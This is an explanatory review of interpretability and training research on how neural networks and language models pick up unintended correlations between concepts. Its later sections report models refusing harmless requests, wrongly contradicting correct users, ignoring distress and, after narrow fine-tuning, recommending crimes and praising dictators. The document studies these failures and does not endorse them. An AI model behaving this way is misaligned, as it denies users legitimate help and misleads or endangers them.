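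This doesn't prove that the network itself mixes these concepts. Each standard vector in the study equals half the difference between the average representation with the concept and the average without it. Similar averages gave the two perfectly separate factors of the invented menu almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.997. Likewise, the average photograph of someone with a necktie contains more moustache than the average photograph of someone without one, so the difference between them includes some moustache.

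Balancing the examples would remove this problem. We can compare healthy and indulgent dishes separately among the plain descriptions and among the vivid ones, then average the two differences. If the representation keeps the factors at right angles, the cosine falls from 0.997 to 0. It is 0.8 in the overlapping layout and 1 in the merged one. But half of each comparison depends on a cell with only 20 descriptions, so the result could be noisy, and if the menu had no exceptions, we couldn't calculate it.

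Erogullari and colleagues instead adjusted all the vectors together, using a loss of the form

fit to the concepts + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors and I is the identity matrix, so the second term penalises any pair of vectors that isn't perpendicular, and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The vectors became almost perpendicular and on average detected their concepts nearly as well as before, though some, such as "young", got worse. The new "necktie" vector added a necktie without the moustache. If α was too large, the vectors were perpendicular but no longer matched their concepts.

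The researchers also tested removing a concept from the representation. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary "timestamp" vector made the classifier slightly better on pictures where the timestamp was misleading, but much worse on clean ones. Removing the adjusted vector worked well on both.

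Making the two vectors perpendicular assumes that the network's own directions are perpendicular. If the averages caused the overlap, this can bring the vectors closer to the true directions. But if the true directions overlap, as in the layout with a cosine of 0.8, at least one of the perpendicular vectors must be wrong.

### Birth years and first jobs

Language models present the same puzzle. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict numbers such as a person's birth year or a city's population from the representations of Llama and Qwen models. They then tested whether a probe for one attribute could also predict another. The probe for the year a person started working predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

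These two years are strongly correlated in real life, so some of this is unavoidable. To allow for it, the researchers used *partial correlation*, which measures the link between A and B with C held fixed:

(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

For example, if a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two attributes, and the attributes have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the partial correlation with either attribute is only 0.31. These were the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

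| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Partial correlation with its own attribute | Partial correlation with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The "start of work" probe mostly detects birth year. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two attributes in overlapping directions and that the better-known one dominates. But the directions could also be separate, with birth year changing the representation more. A probe trained on correlated examples would then follow birth year anyway. To decide between these explanations, we would need to train probes on people who started work unusually early or late for their age.

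### Present but unused

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for the concepts that a network relies on. The method takes a layer's representations of a few hundred examples, along with labels for all the suspected concepts and for the outcome the network should predict. It finds the mix of concepts and the direction in the layer that vary together most strongly, removes them, and repeats the search on what remains. Then it divides the variance along each direction among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets only the variance that the earlier ones can't explain.

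Suppose that in a hypothetical medical network, the scanner setting alone explains 50% of the variance in a layer, the patient's age alone explains 45%, and the two together explain 52%. Separate tests would make both look important. If the scanner setting has the larger weight, ICON attributes 50% to it and 2% to age, leaving 48% unexplained.

Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated images, where they knew how much each concept mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, one simpler method was slightly better. When irrelevant concepts became correlated with relevant ones (r = 0.6), their importance as measured by linear probes rose to between 8 and 12 times its earlier level, while their importance as measured by ICON rose by at most a fifth.

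In a test with skin-cancer images, researchers added the outline of a microscope lens to some melanoma images, then examined a network that had never seen the lens in training. As they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance in the last two layers to the lens, while ICON attributed less than 1%. The lens was detectable in this network's early layers but not in its later ones. In networks that had learned to rely on the lens, it remained detectable up to the output, where its share of the importance reached 43% in the most affected network.

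ICON also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It attributed the final layer's representation mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports that attribution.

However, ICON assigns all shared variance to the concept with the larger weight. In the invented example, either concept could explain 43 of the percentage points, and ICON gives them all to the scanner setting. A network that used both concepts could produce the same result. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that shared variance can't be uniquely assigned to one concept and recommend following up with other tests. ICON also can't find concepts that nobody has labelled, and it may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

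### Feature hedging

*Sparse autoencoders* look for directions without using labels. They express a representation as a sum of a few entries, called *latents*, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each latent stands for one feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this fails when the dictionary is too small and the features are correlated.

The simplest example has two features at right angles and a dictionary with one latent. The first feature is present in 25% of examples, and the second is present in 5%, always alongside the first. The latent should represent only the first feature, but it also included the second, about a quarter as strongly.

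We can work out why. A latent that points exactly along the first feature reconstructs 20% of the examples perfectly. In the 5% that contain both features it misses the second one completely, with a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.05. If we tilt the latent to include 0.24 units of the second feature for each unit of the first, the error rises to about 0.05 on the 20% but falls to about 0.55 on the 5%. The average is then 0.038. Training minimises this error, so it favours the mixed latent. (This calculation leaves out the autoencoder's offset and its penalty for using too many latents, which doesn't solve the problem in this example.)

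The original representation kept the features perfectly separate, but the tool mixed them. If two features occur together less often than chance, the latent includes a negative amount of the second feature. When the features were correlated but each could also occur alone, adding a second latent stopped the mixing.

Real language models probably have more features than any dictionary built so far. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had included parts of the features the new latents learned, those parts should leave the old latents. This happened much less in larger dictionaries, but did not stop even with 65,536 latents.

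Larger dictionaries have their own problem, called *absorption*. A latent for American cities might not activate for New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. Autoencoders that build their dictionary in nested levels reduce absorption, but the small inner levels hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved several test scores by giving the inner levels less weight, but this did not eliminate either problem.

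### Changing one attribute at a time

A more direct test is to change one factor inside the network and see what else changes in its answers. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this. Suppose a language model is completing "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers replace the part of the representation that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". If they make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

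The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the *isolation* score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average, so an edit that did nothing would get about 50%, with almost no cause and perfect isolation. These were some of the results for Llama2-7B:

| Method | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
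| Replace the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS learns which directions to replace from examples of the desired answers. The version in the last row also learns from examples in which the answer should stay the same. The sparse autoencoder did no better on this measure than leaving the model unchanged.

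All five methods that learned from labelled examples struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude, though continent and language could be separated. This difficulty is better evidence that the network itself links the attributes than similarity between two probes would be, because some of the methods were trained specifically to keep them apart. It isn't conclusive, since the researchers looked only at the last token of each name. It's also debatable whether a city's language should stay French when its country is changed to Japan.

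Later methods have not clearly outperformed DAS. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a broader benchmark, again found that DAS was the best method for locating a given variable, and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a better sparse autoencoder, with a cause score of 0.6 and an isolation score of 0.65 on RAVEL, but its setup differs from the 2024 one. *C²R* (2026) reduced absorption but left the RAVEL score about the same, so reducing absorption doesn't necessarily improve control.

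*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results on MIB. But a more flexible method may do some of the separating itself, so its success is weaker evidence about how the network stores the factors. For this reason, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, used only linear directions. Their method learns from the model's own answers and doesn't need correct answers. It matched DAS on MIB with the same amount of data and training, but on RAVEL it did worse than DAS for every model and attribute they measured.

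A high cause score also needs careful interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that replacing one learned direction can change a model's output more than replacing the whole representation. In one film-review example, replacing a direction that DAS had learned in the last layer moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole representation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the remaining directions must have an effect of about −2. DAS had found a direction whose effect the rest of the representation normally counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole representation instead of moving the answer as far as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

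## What unintended links do language models learn in training?

A language model can learn an unintended link between two factors in either of its two main training stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict a huge amount of text. In *post-training*, developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant.

Suppose we fine-tune a large language model on the invented menu descriptions without the 40 exceptions. If it then describes every healthy dish plainly, it could have learned to link healthy food with plain writing from those descriptions. But suppose it also starts to answer questions about the weather like a waiter. The menu never mentions the weather, so the model can't have learned this behavior directly from it. More likely, the model had already learned from its pretraining text to connect this way of writing with a certain kind of person, and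 fine-tuning activated the connection.

To test whether the fine-tuning data created a link, we can remove the correlation from that data and train again. This test works less well for an inherited link, because one of the two factors may not appear in the fine-tuning data.

### Is 5 + 8 = 13?

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many datasets, each of which teaches one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the prompts in one of these datasets also share an irrelevant feature. If the coding prompts use unusually formal words, for example, the model may learn that formal words call for code. The off-diagonal examples that would correct this are formal prompts that don't need code and informal prompts that do.

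In a well-known example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It rejected most sums of small numbers this way, although it clearly had the right answer.

Haiku's answer depended heavily on the wording. Murray and colleagues asked it whether 2 + 5 = 7 in about 60 different ways, 20 times each. Haiku answered no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear rule that separated the wordings that produced the mistake from those that didn't, and they didn't trace this particular mistake to Haiku's training data.

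### Searching for misplaced behaviour

To find such failures automatically, Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It needs a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is about cars". It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
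2. Give the prompts to the model under test, and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
4. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights to pick attributes in the next round.

For example, if three kept prompts score 90, 80 and 30, an attribute shared by the first two gets a weight of 170 (90 + 80), and one that appears only in the third gets 30. The next round is almost six times as likely to pick the shared attribute. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each search tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

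They took 75 prompts for each combination of model and behaviour. The table gives the percentage of those prompts that produced a clear failure:

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
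| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

SURF selected the prompts because they made the model fail, so these percentages don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The 100% for Sonnet 4.5 means that all 75 selected prompts led to an unwarranted refusal. A low percentage is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed failures. The companies behind the commercial models in the table have since released newer ones.

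The failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. For most behaviours, the models failed in tens of percent of cases. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its Claude models, greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

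A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches for the training examples behind a failure. TURF requires access to the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has released all of the model's post-training data.

In TURF, a language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and each response. TURF groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a faulty answer, it identifies the features most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples", and finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data. It then counts how often each cluster appears among the prompts paired with those responses. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

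Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used elaborate language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Small datasets can also teach a model unintended links. Of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples, 220 teach it about its own identity, including that Ai2 made it. The model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models.

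TURF's counts aren't adjusted for how common a feature is in the training data overall, so a feature that appears almost everywhere could get a high count without triggering anything. The counts suggest which correlations to test, but we have to change the data to find out whether a correlation caused the behaviour.

### Changing Tülu 3's training data

Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's tendency to reject true facts to its training data, which includes about 11,000 prompts that train it to push back against users. Around 250 of these are questions about when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses reject the claim. In these examples, questions of this form always have a false premise. After training, the model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

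The researchers varied the number of these false-invention examples in training, and the number of questions about real inventions that the response answered normally. Either removing the false inventions or adding the real ones, which are the off-diagonal examples here, made the models reject fewer true inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case, so they hadn't become more willing to accept claims in general. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the models reject fewer true facts, which suggests that the general training to push back had strengthened the link.

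Another experiment examined a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and 93% of the prompts with parts labelled "1." and "2." have a response with the phrase. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the training data, the trained model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the mixture changed how often the model used it.

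Other tests change the prompt instead of the data. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets has many prompts written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, and many responses that use the Python tool SymPy. Tülu 3 can't run this tool, so it makes up the results. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning made the model use SymPy 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. Similarly, rewriting 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks shortened Tülu 3's answers by 70% on average and reduced its accuracy by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which has different training data, hardly changed. These tests show that the formatting triggers the behaviour, but the comparison with Qwen2 is only indirect evidence that the behaviour comes from the training data.

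The retraining experiments covered only the stage in which Tülu 3 learns from example responses. In the released versions, later training stages strengthened some links and weakened others but did not generally remove them. Larger models also had these links, including the one with 405 billion parameters.

### Goblins

Rewards can also create unintended links. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that suited "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

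The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt was present. The company suspects a feedback loop in which answers with goblins became training examples for later models.

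OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. There is strong evidence that the reward originally caused the goblin mentions, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without it.

### From country music to politics

In other cases, the fine-tuning data contains only one side of the link. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) mentions an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model learned to give birds their nineteenth-century names. The model then generally acted as if it were from the nineteenth century. The bird names indicated the period, but the model must have learned in pretraining what else belongs to that period.

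Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, looked for a similar effect in politics. They fine-tuned some versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, and fine-tuned others on 100 questions about music. In one set of music answers the assistant preferred country, and in the other it preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. None of the economics or music answers mentioned parties or politicians.

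The researchers then gave the models three sets of political questions written by people. The first column below shows how much closer a model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans' in American opinion surveys. The second gives its score on the economic axis of the Political Compass test, where negative numbers are left-wing. The third shows how much it agreed with the AfD, the rightmost party in the German parliament, on a German voting guide.

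| Fine-tuning data | Closer to Democrats (+) or Republicans (−) | Political Compass, economic axis | Agreement with the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.047 | −8.4 | 24% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.072 | −10.0 | 18% |
| Balanced economics | +0.034 | −3.5 | 34% |
| Right-leaning economics | +0.008 | −4.0 | 34% |
| Left-coded music | +0.076 | −9.6 | 18% |
| Right-coded music | −0.058 | +3.4 | 89% |

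The right-coded music answers had by far the largest effect, but they express more than a taste for country. One recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which already suggests a certain kind of speaker.

The results for economics are less clear. On two of the three tests, training on balanced answers moved the model to the right about as far as training on right-leaning ones. Much of that shift may therefore come from training on economics, or from fine-tuning in general, rather than from the slant of the answers. The two economics models also scored the same on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views. A language-model judge gave both an average extremity of 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.09 for the original model and 0.65 for the model trained on right-coded music.

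The effect was also weaker in Gemma 3. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on that model, scoring political lean from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on left-leaning economics answers shifted its score 0.087 to the left, and training on right-leaning ones shifted it 0.039 to the right. Balanced answers shifted it 0.060 to the right, more than the right-leaning answers did.

To see how much of the link existed before fine-tuning, the researchers put five training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. With left-leaning examples, its answers on other topics mostly moved left by 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 after fine-tuning, so the original model could already make most of this connection. Right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted answers about economics to the right but had little consistent effect on other topics.

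Some of the links may be simple associations between words. When asked to choose between physical directions, such as left or right at a fork, the original model picked right or an equivalent option 47% of the time. Training on right-leaning economics raised this to about 54%, while training on left-leaning economics lowered it to about 41%. The choice between east and west didn't change.

### Food safety in a wellness voice

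Graham and colleagues also used food to test whether tone alone could change a model's attitude to science. They wrote two sets of accurate answers to 100 food-safety questions. One sounded like a scientist, and the other like a wellness magazine, with phrases about keeping food "wholesome" and pure. A language-model judge then scored the fine-tuned models' answers on other topics from 0 for scientific to 1 for credulous:

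| Topic | Original GPT-4.1 | Change with scientific tone | Change with wellness tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| Gardening | 0.17 | −0.11 | +0.43 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 |
| Unrelated control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 |

The wellness answers didn't teach the model any false claims about gardening or architecture. The likely explanation is that this tone often accompanies credulity in pretraining text, much as vivid wording accompanies indulgent food on menus.

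The control questions shifted as well, by 0.27 in each direction, so the scores probably reflect the tone of the answers as well as their substance. Still, there was a practical difference in another test, where users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping insulin. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, where 1 means full pushback. The score rose to 0.82 with the scientific tone and fell to 0.58 with the wellness tone.

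The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate tone, because the two sets of answers also differ somewhat in content. In the published example about bacteria, the scientific answer explains growth rates and acidity in detail, while the wellness answer covers checking the refrigerator and following the two-hour rule.

### Sports teams

Terry's own experiment found no such political link. One version of Qwen2.5-32B learned to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another learned to name teams from coastal states. Each was trained on just under 100 examples. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

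The two fine-tuned models gave similar answers to most questions, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. Their answers favored gun rights more than the original model's did, but also supported abortion. Their answers also varied much more than those of the original model, which put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. For example, both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always chose 9.

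Many of these answers may be noise. The coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection," when asked to explain a rating of 9 for abortion. Terry also suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions in the first place, since the original model usually denies having any.

This doesn't contradict the country music result. A team's name carries much less information about the speaker than a sentence about filthy lyrics, and Terry used a different model and only nine questions. Neither study tried both kinds of data on the same model, so we can't tell which of these differences matters. But the sports result shows that a regional stereotype doesn't always become a political link in a fine-tuned model.

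### From one bad habit to many

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow bad habit also picks up broader ones. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and found that it also recommended crimes and praised dictators, with misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reports 15.9% misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 after training on a taste for unpopular music and architecture. One explanation is that different bad habits share internal features. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, restored the original outputs of five small components in a model trained on risky financial advice, which cut misaligned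 answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. Three of the five also ranked highly in models trained on bad medical or sports advice. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that in one model the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (cosine −0.04). Another explanation is that the model infers a character who would give such answers. Nadaf found directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit. Li and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts that resembled the training data, which is evidence against a complete change of character. The links might come from pretraining text, where villains tend to have several vices. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026),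 in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, matched the relevant features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from them did. These explanations are compatible, since pretraining text could create shared features that represent a character. The evidence is strongest for features that exist before fine-tuning and weakest for their origin in particular texts, because none of these studies changed the pretraining data.

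How far a habit spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other topics, including cooking. They also trained models to flatter users. If p is the share of bad answers on the training topic and q the share on another topic, the results roughly follow

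Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the habit and the two topics. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice 16% of the time. If the medical figure rose to 84%, the cooking figure would rise to 31%.

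Different models mostly followed the same line for a given pair of topics. Lines fitted to four models typically explained 67% of the variance in the fifth for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. The flattery lines were close to q = p, so a model trained to flatter users who asked legal questions flattered users about as often on other topics. Training only the last few layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to flattery.

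## Which training objectives produce disentangled representations?

Ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for mixing two factors, as long as its output fits the data. Researchers have designed objectives that penalise this mixing, and most of the early ones modify the variational autoencoder. In this model, an *encoder* turns a picture into latent variables, and a *decoder* rebuilds the picture from them.

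The encoder doesn't give a latent variable a single value. It gives a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training maximises

quality of the rebuilt picture − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's set of bell curves for picture x, p(z) is the prior (a standard bell curve for each latent variable), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For one latent variable, this divergence equals

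½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A latent variable with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every picture adds nothing to the KL penalty and gives the decoder no information. Recording that a strawberry is one standard deviation larger than average adds 0.82 nats to the penalty if s is 0.5 and 2.31 nats if s is 0.1. The model therefore records a detail precisely only if this improves the reconstructed picture enough to outweigh the added penalty.

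β-VAE, from 2017, multiplies this cost by a number β, usually greater than 1. If we average the cost over the dataset, it splits into three parts: how much the latent variables reveal about the picture, how much they depend on one another, and how far each one's own distribution is from the prior. The middle part is the *total correlation*, which is zero only if the latent variables are independent. A higher β puts pressure on the total correlation, but it also makes all information more expensive, so the pictures tend to get blurrier.

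FactorVAE (2018) adds a penalty for the total correlation alone. To estimate the total correlation, it shuffles the values of each latent variable separately within a batch, which breaks any link between the variables. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the shuffled codes from the real ones, and the encoder learns to make them hard to tell apart.

Locatello and colleagues proved that independence doesn't determine the axes of the representation, so these methods also depend on other tendencies of the network. Träuble and colleagues cite a result that variational autoencoders tend to align their latent variables with the directions in which the data vary most, because each variable has its own noise. This can help when the factors are independent. But when two correlated factors have equal variance, these directions are their sum and difference, so a latent variable aligned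 with either direction mixes the two factors.

### The experiment with 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested six such methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on images whose factors they controlled. They ran each method with six settings and five random seeds, which gave 180 models for each version of the data and 2,880 across all 16 versions. They trained another 1,380 models to test a repair.

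In each version, the researchers linked two factors and left the others independent. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ² )

so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. To measure entanglement, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent variables. Two factors get a high score if the predictions of both rely heavily on the same latent variable. These are the results for Shapes3D, the simple three-dimensional scenes in which object size and viewing angle rose together:

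| σ | Approximate correlation | How much rarer a mismatch of half the range is than an exact match | Score for size and angle | Score for a typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 23 times | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.2 times | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.3 times | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No link | 0 | Equally common | 0.08 | 0.08 |

(The correlations follow from the formula if the factors can take any value in their range. The pictures use a fixed set of sizes and angles, so the true figures differ slightly.)

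The methods worked when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong. FactorVAE, which penalises dependence most directly, scored 0.03 when size and angle were independent, better than β-VAE's 0.08 (lower is better). When the two were strongly correlated (σ = 0.2), it scored 0.48, worse than β-VAE's 0.38. The gap between the correlated pair and the other pairs was smaller on the two other datasets, at 0.17 versus 0.13 for flat shapes and 0.20 versus 0.16 for a robot arm.

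Standard measures of disentanglement can miss this problem because they average over all the factors. The disentanglement part of the *DCI* score, one of the most common measures, gives a latent variable 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Shapes3D has six factors, so a latent variable that mixes two of them equally gets 1 − ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.61. A model with four perfect latent variables and two that mix size and angle equally would still average 0.87. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the standard scores as the correlation grew, although DCI revealed the entanglement when they calculated it for the two correlated factors alone.

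The researchers also examined how their entangled model could rebuild combinations missing from its training data, such as large objects at small viewing angles. When they plotted its two mixed latent variables, pictures with the same object size lay along one set of slanted lines and pictures with the same angle lay along another. Pictures of the missing combinations fell roughly where these lines would cross if extended. The latent variables therefore contained enough information to distinguish size from angle, but their axes ran diagonally across the grid formed by the lines.

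### Two repairs

A slanted grid is easy to straighten with a few labels. In the earlier example of two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.9, the entangled code was u and v, and we can recover the factors from it with

c₁ = 0.97u + 0.22v

c₂ = 0.97u − 0.22v

Träuble and colleagues did the equivalent for their trained models. They found the two latent variables that mattered most for size and angle, fitted a linear regression from these to the labels, and replaced the two variables with its predictions. With 100 labels, about 0.02% of the images in Shapes3D, the score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the score for the other pairs.

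The regression fails if the model spreads the two factors over more than two latent variables, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. A small neural network can replace the regression in these cases, but with 1,000 labels it reduced the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. For colour and size, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The network's labelled examples also came from data without the correlation, so anyone using this method would have to find and label examples that break the correlation.

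The other fix needs no factor labels, but it requires pairs of images that differ in only one factor. During training, the method compares the codes of the two images, estimates which latent variables haven't changed, and averages their values so that they match. Models trained this way often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. Their unfairness scores also fell sharply, sometimes to zero.

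These pairs didn't have to break the correlation. When size changed, the researchers drew the new size from those that normally occur at that viewing angle, so the difference was usually small, but it still showed the model that size could change on its own. The researchers trained another 1,020 models on pairs in which they had set a factor directly, and the results were similar.

### What independence costs

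Funke and colleagues' linear example showed that full labels don't help if the codes must also be independent. We can calculate the cost for the invented food table. The mutual information between health and style is

0.96 × log₂(0.48 / 0.25) + 0.04 × log₂(0.02 / 0.25) = 0.76 bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A complete health code contains one bit about health, and a complete style code contains one bit about style. But because the factors overlap, the two labels together contain only 2 − 0.76 = 1.24 bits. The information that two independent codes have about their own factors can't add up to more than this total, so they must lose at least 0.76 of the 2 bits. If the health code is complete, the style code can hold at most 0.24 bits about style.

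Funke and colleagues prove that, in general, if two factors share any information, independent codes for them can't both be complete. In their linear example, making the best estimate of one factor independent required subtracting 0.46 times the other factor's measurement.

Their weaker requirement is independence given the attribute. If sₖ is the label for attribute k, zₖ is its part of the code and z₋ₖ is the rest, training minimises the sum over all attributes of

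error in predicting sₖ from zₖ + I( zₖ ; z₋ₖ | sₖ )

where I is the *conditional mutual information*, the information that zₖ and the rest of the code share once we know sₖ.

In the menu example, a perfect health code has the same value for every healthy dish, so the penalty is zero. Suppose instead that the code is h + 0.5p, with both factors coded as +1 or −1 as before. Healthy dishes then get 1.5 if the description is plain and 0.5 if it is vivid, so the code reveals the style of a healthy dish, and the penalty is 0.24 bits.

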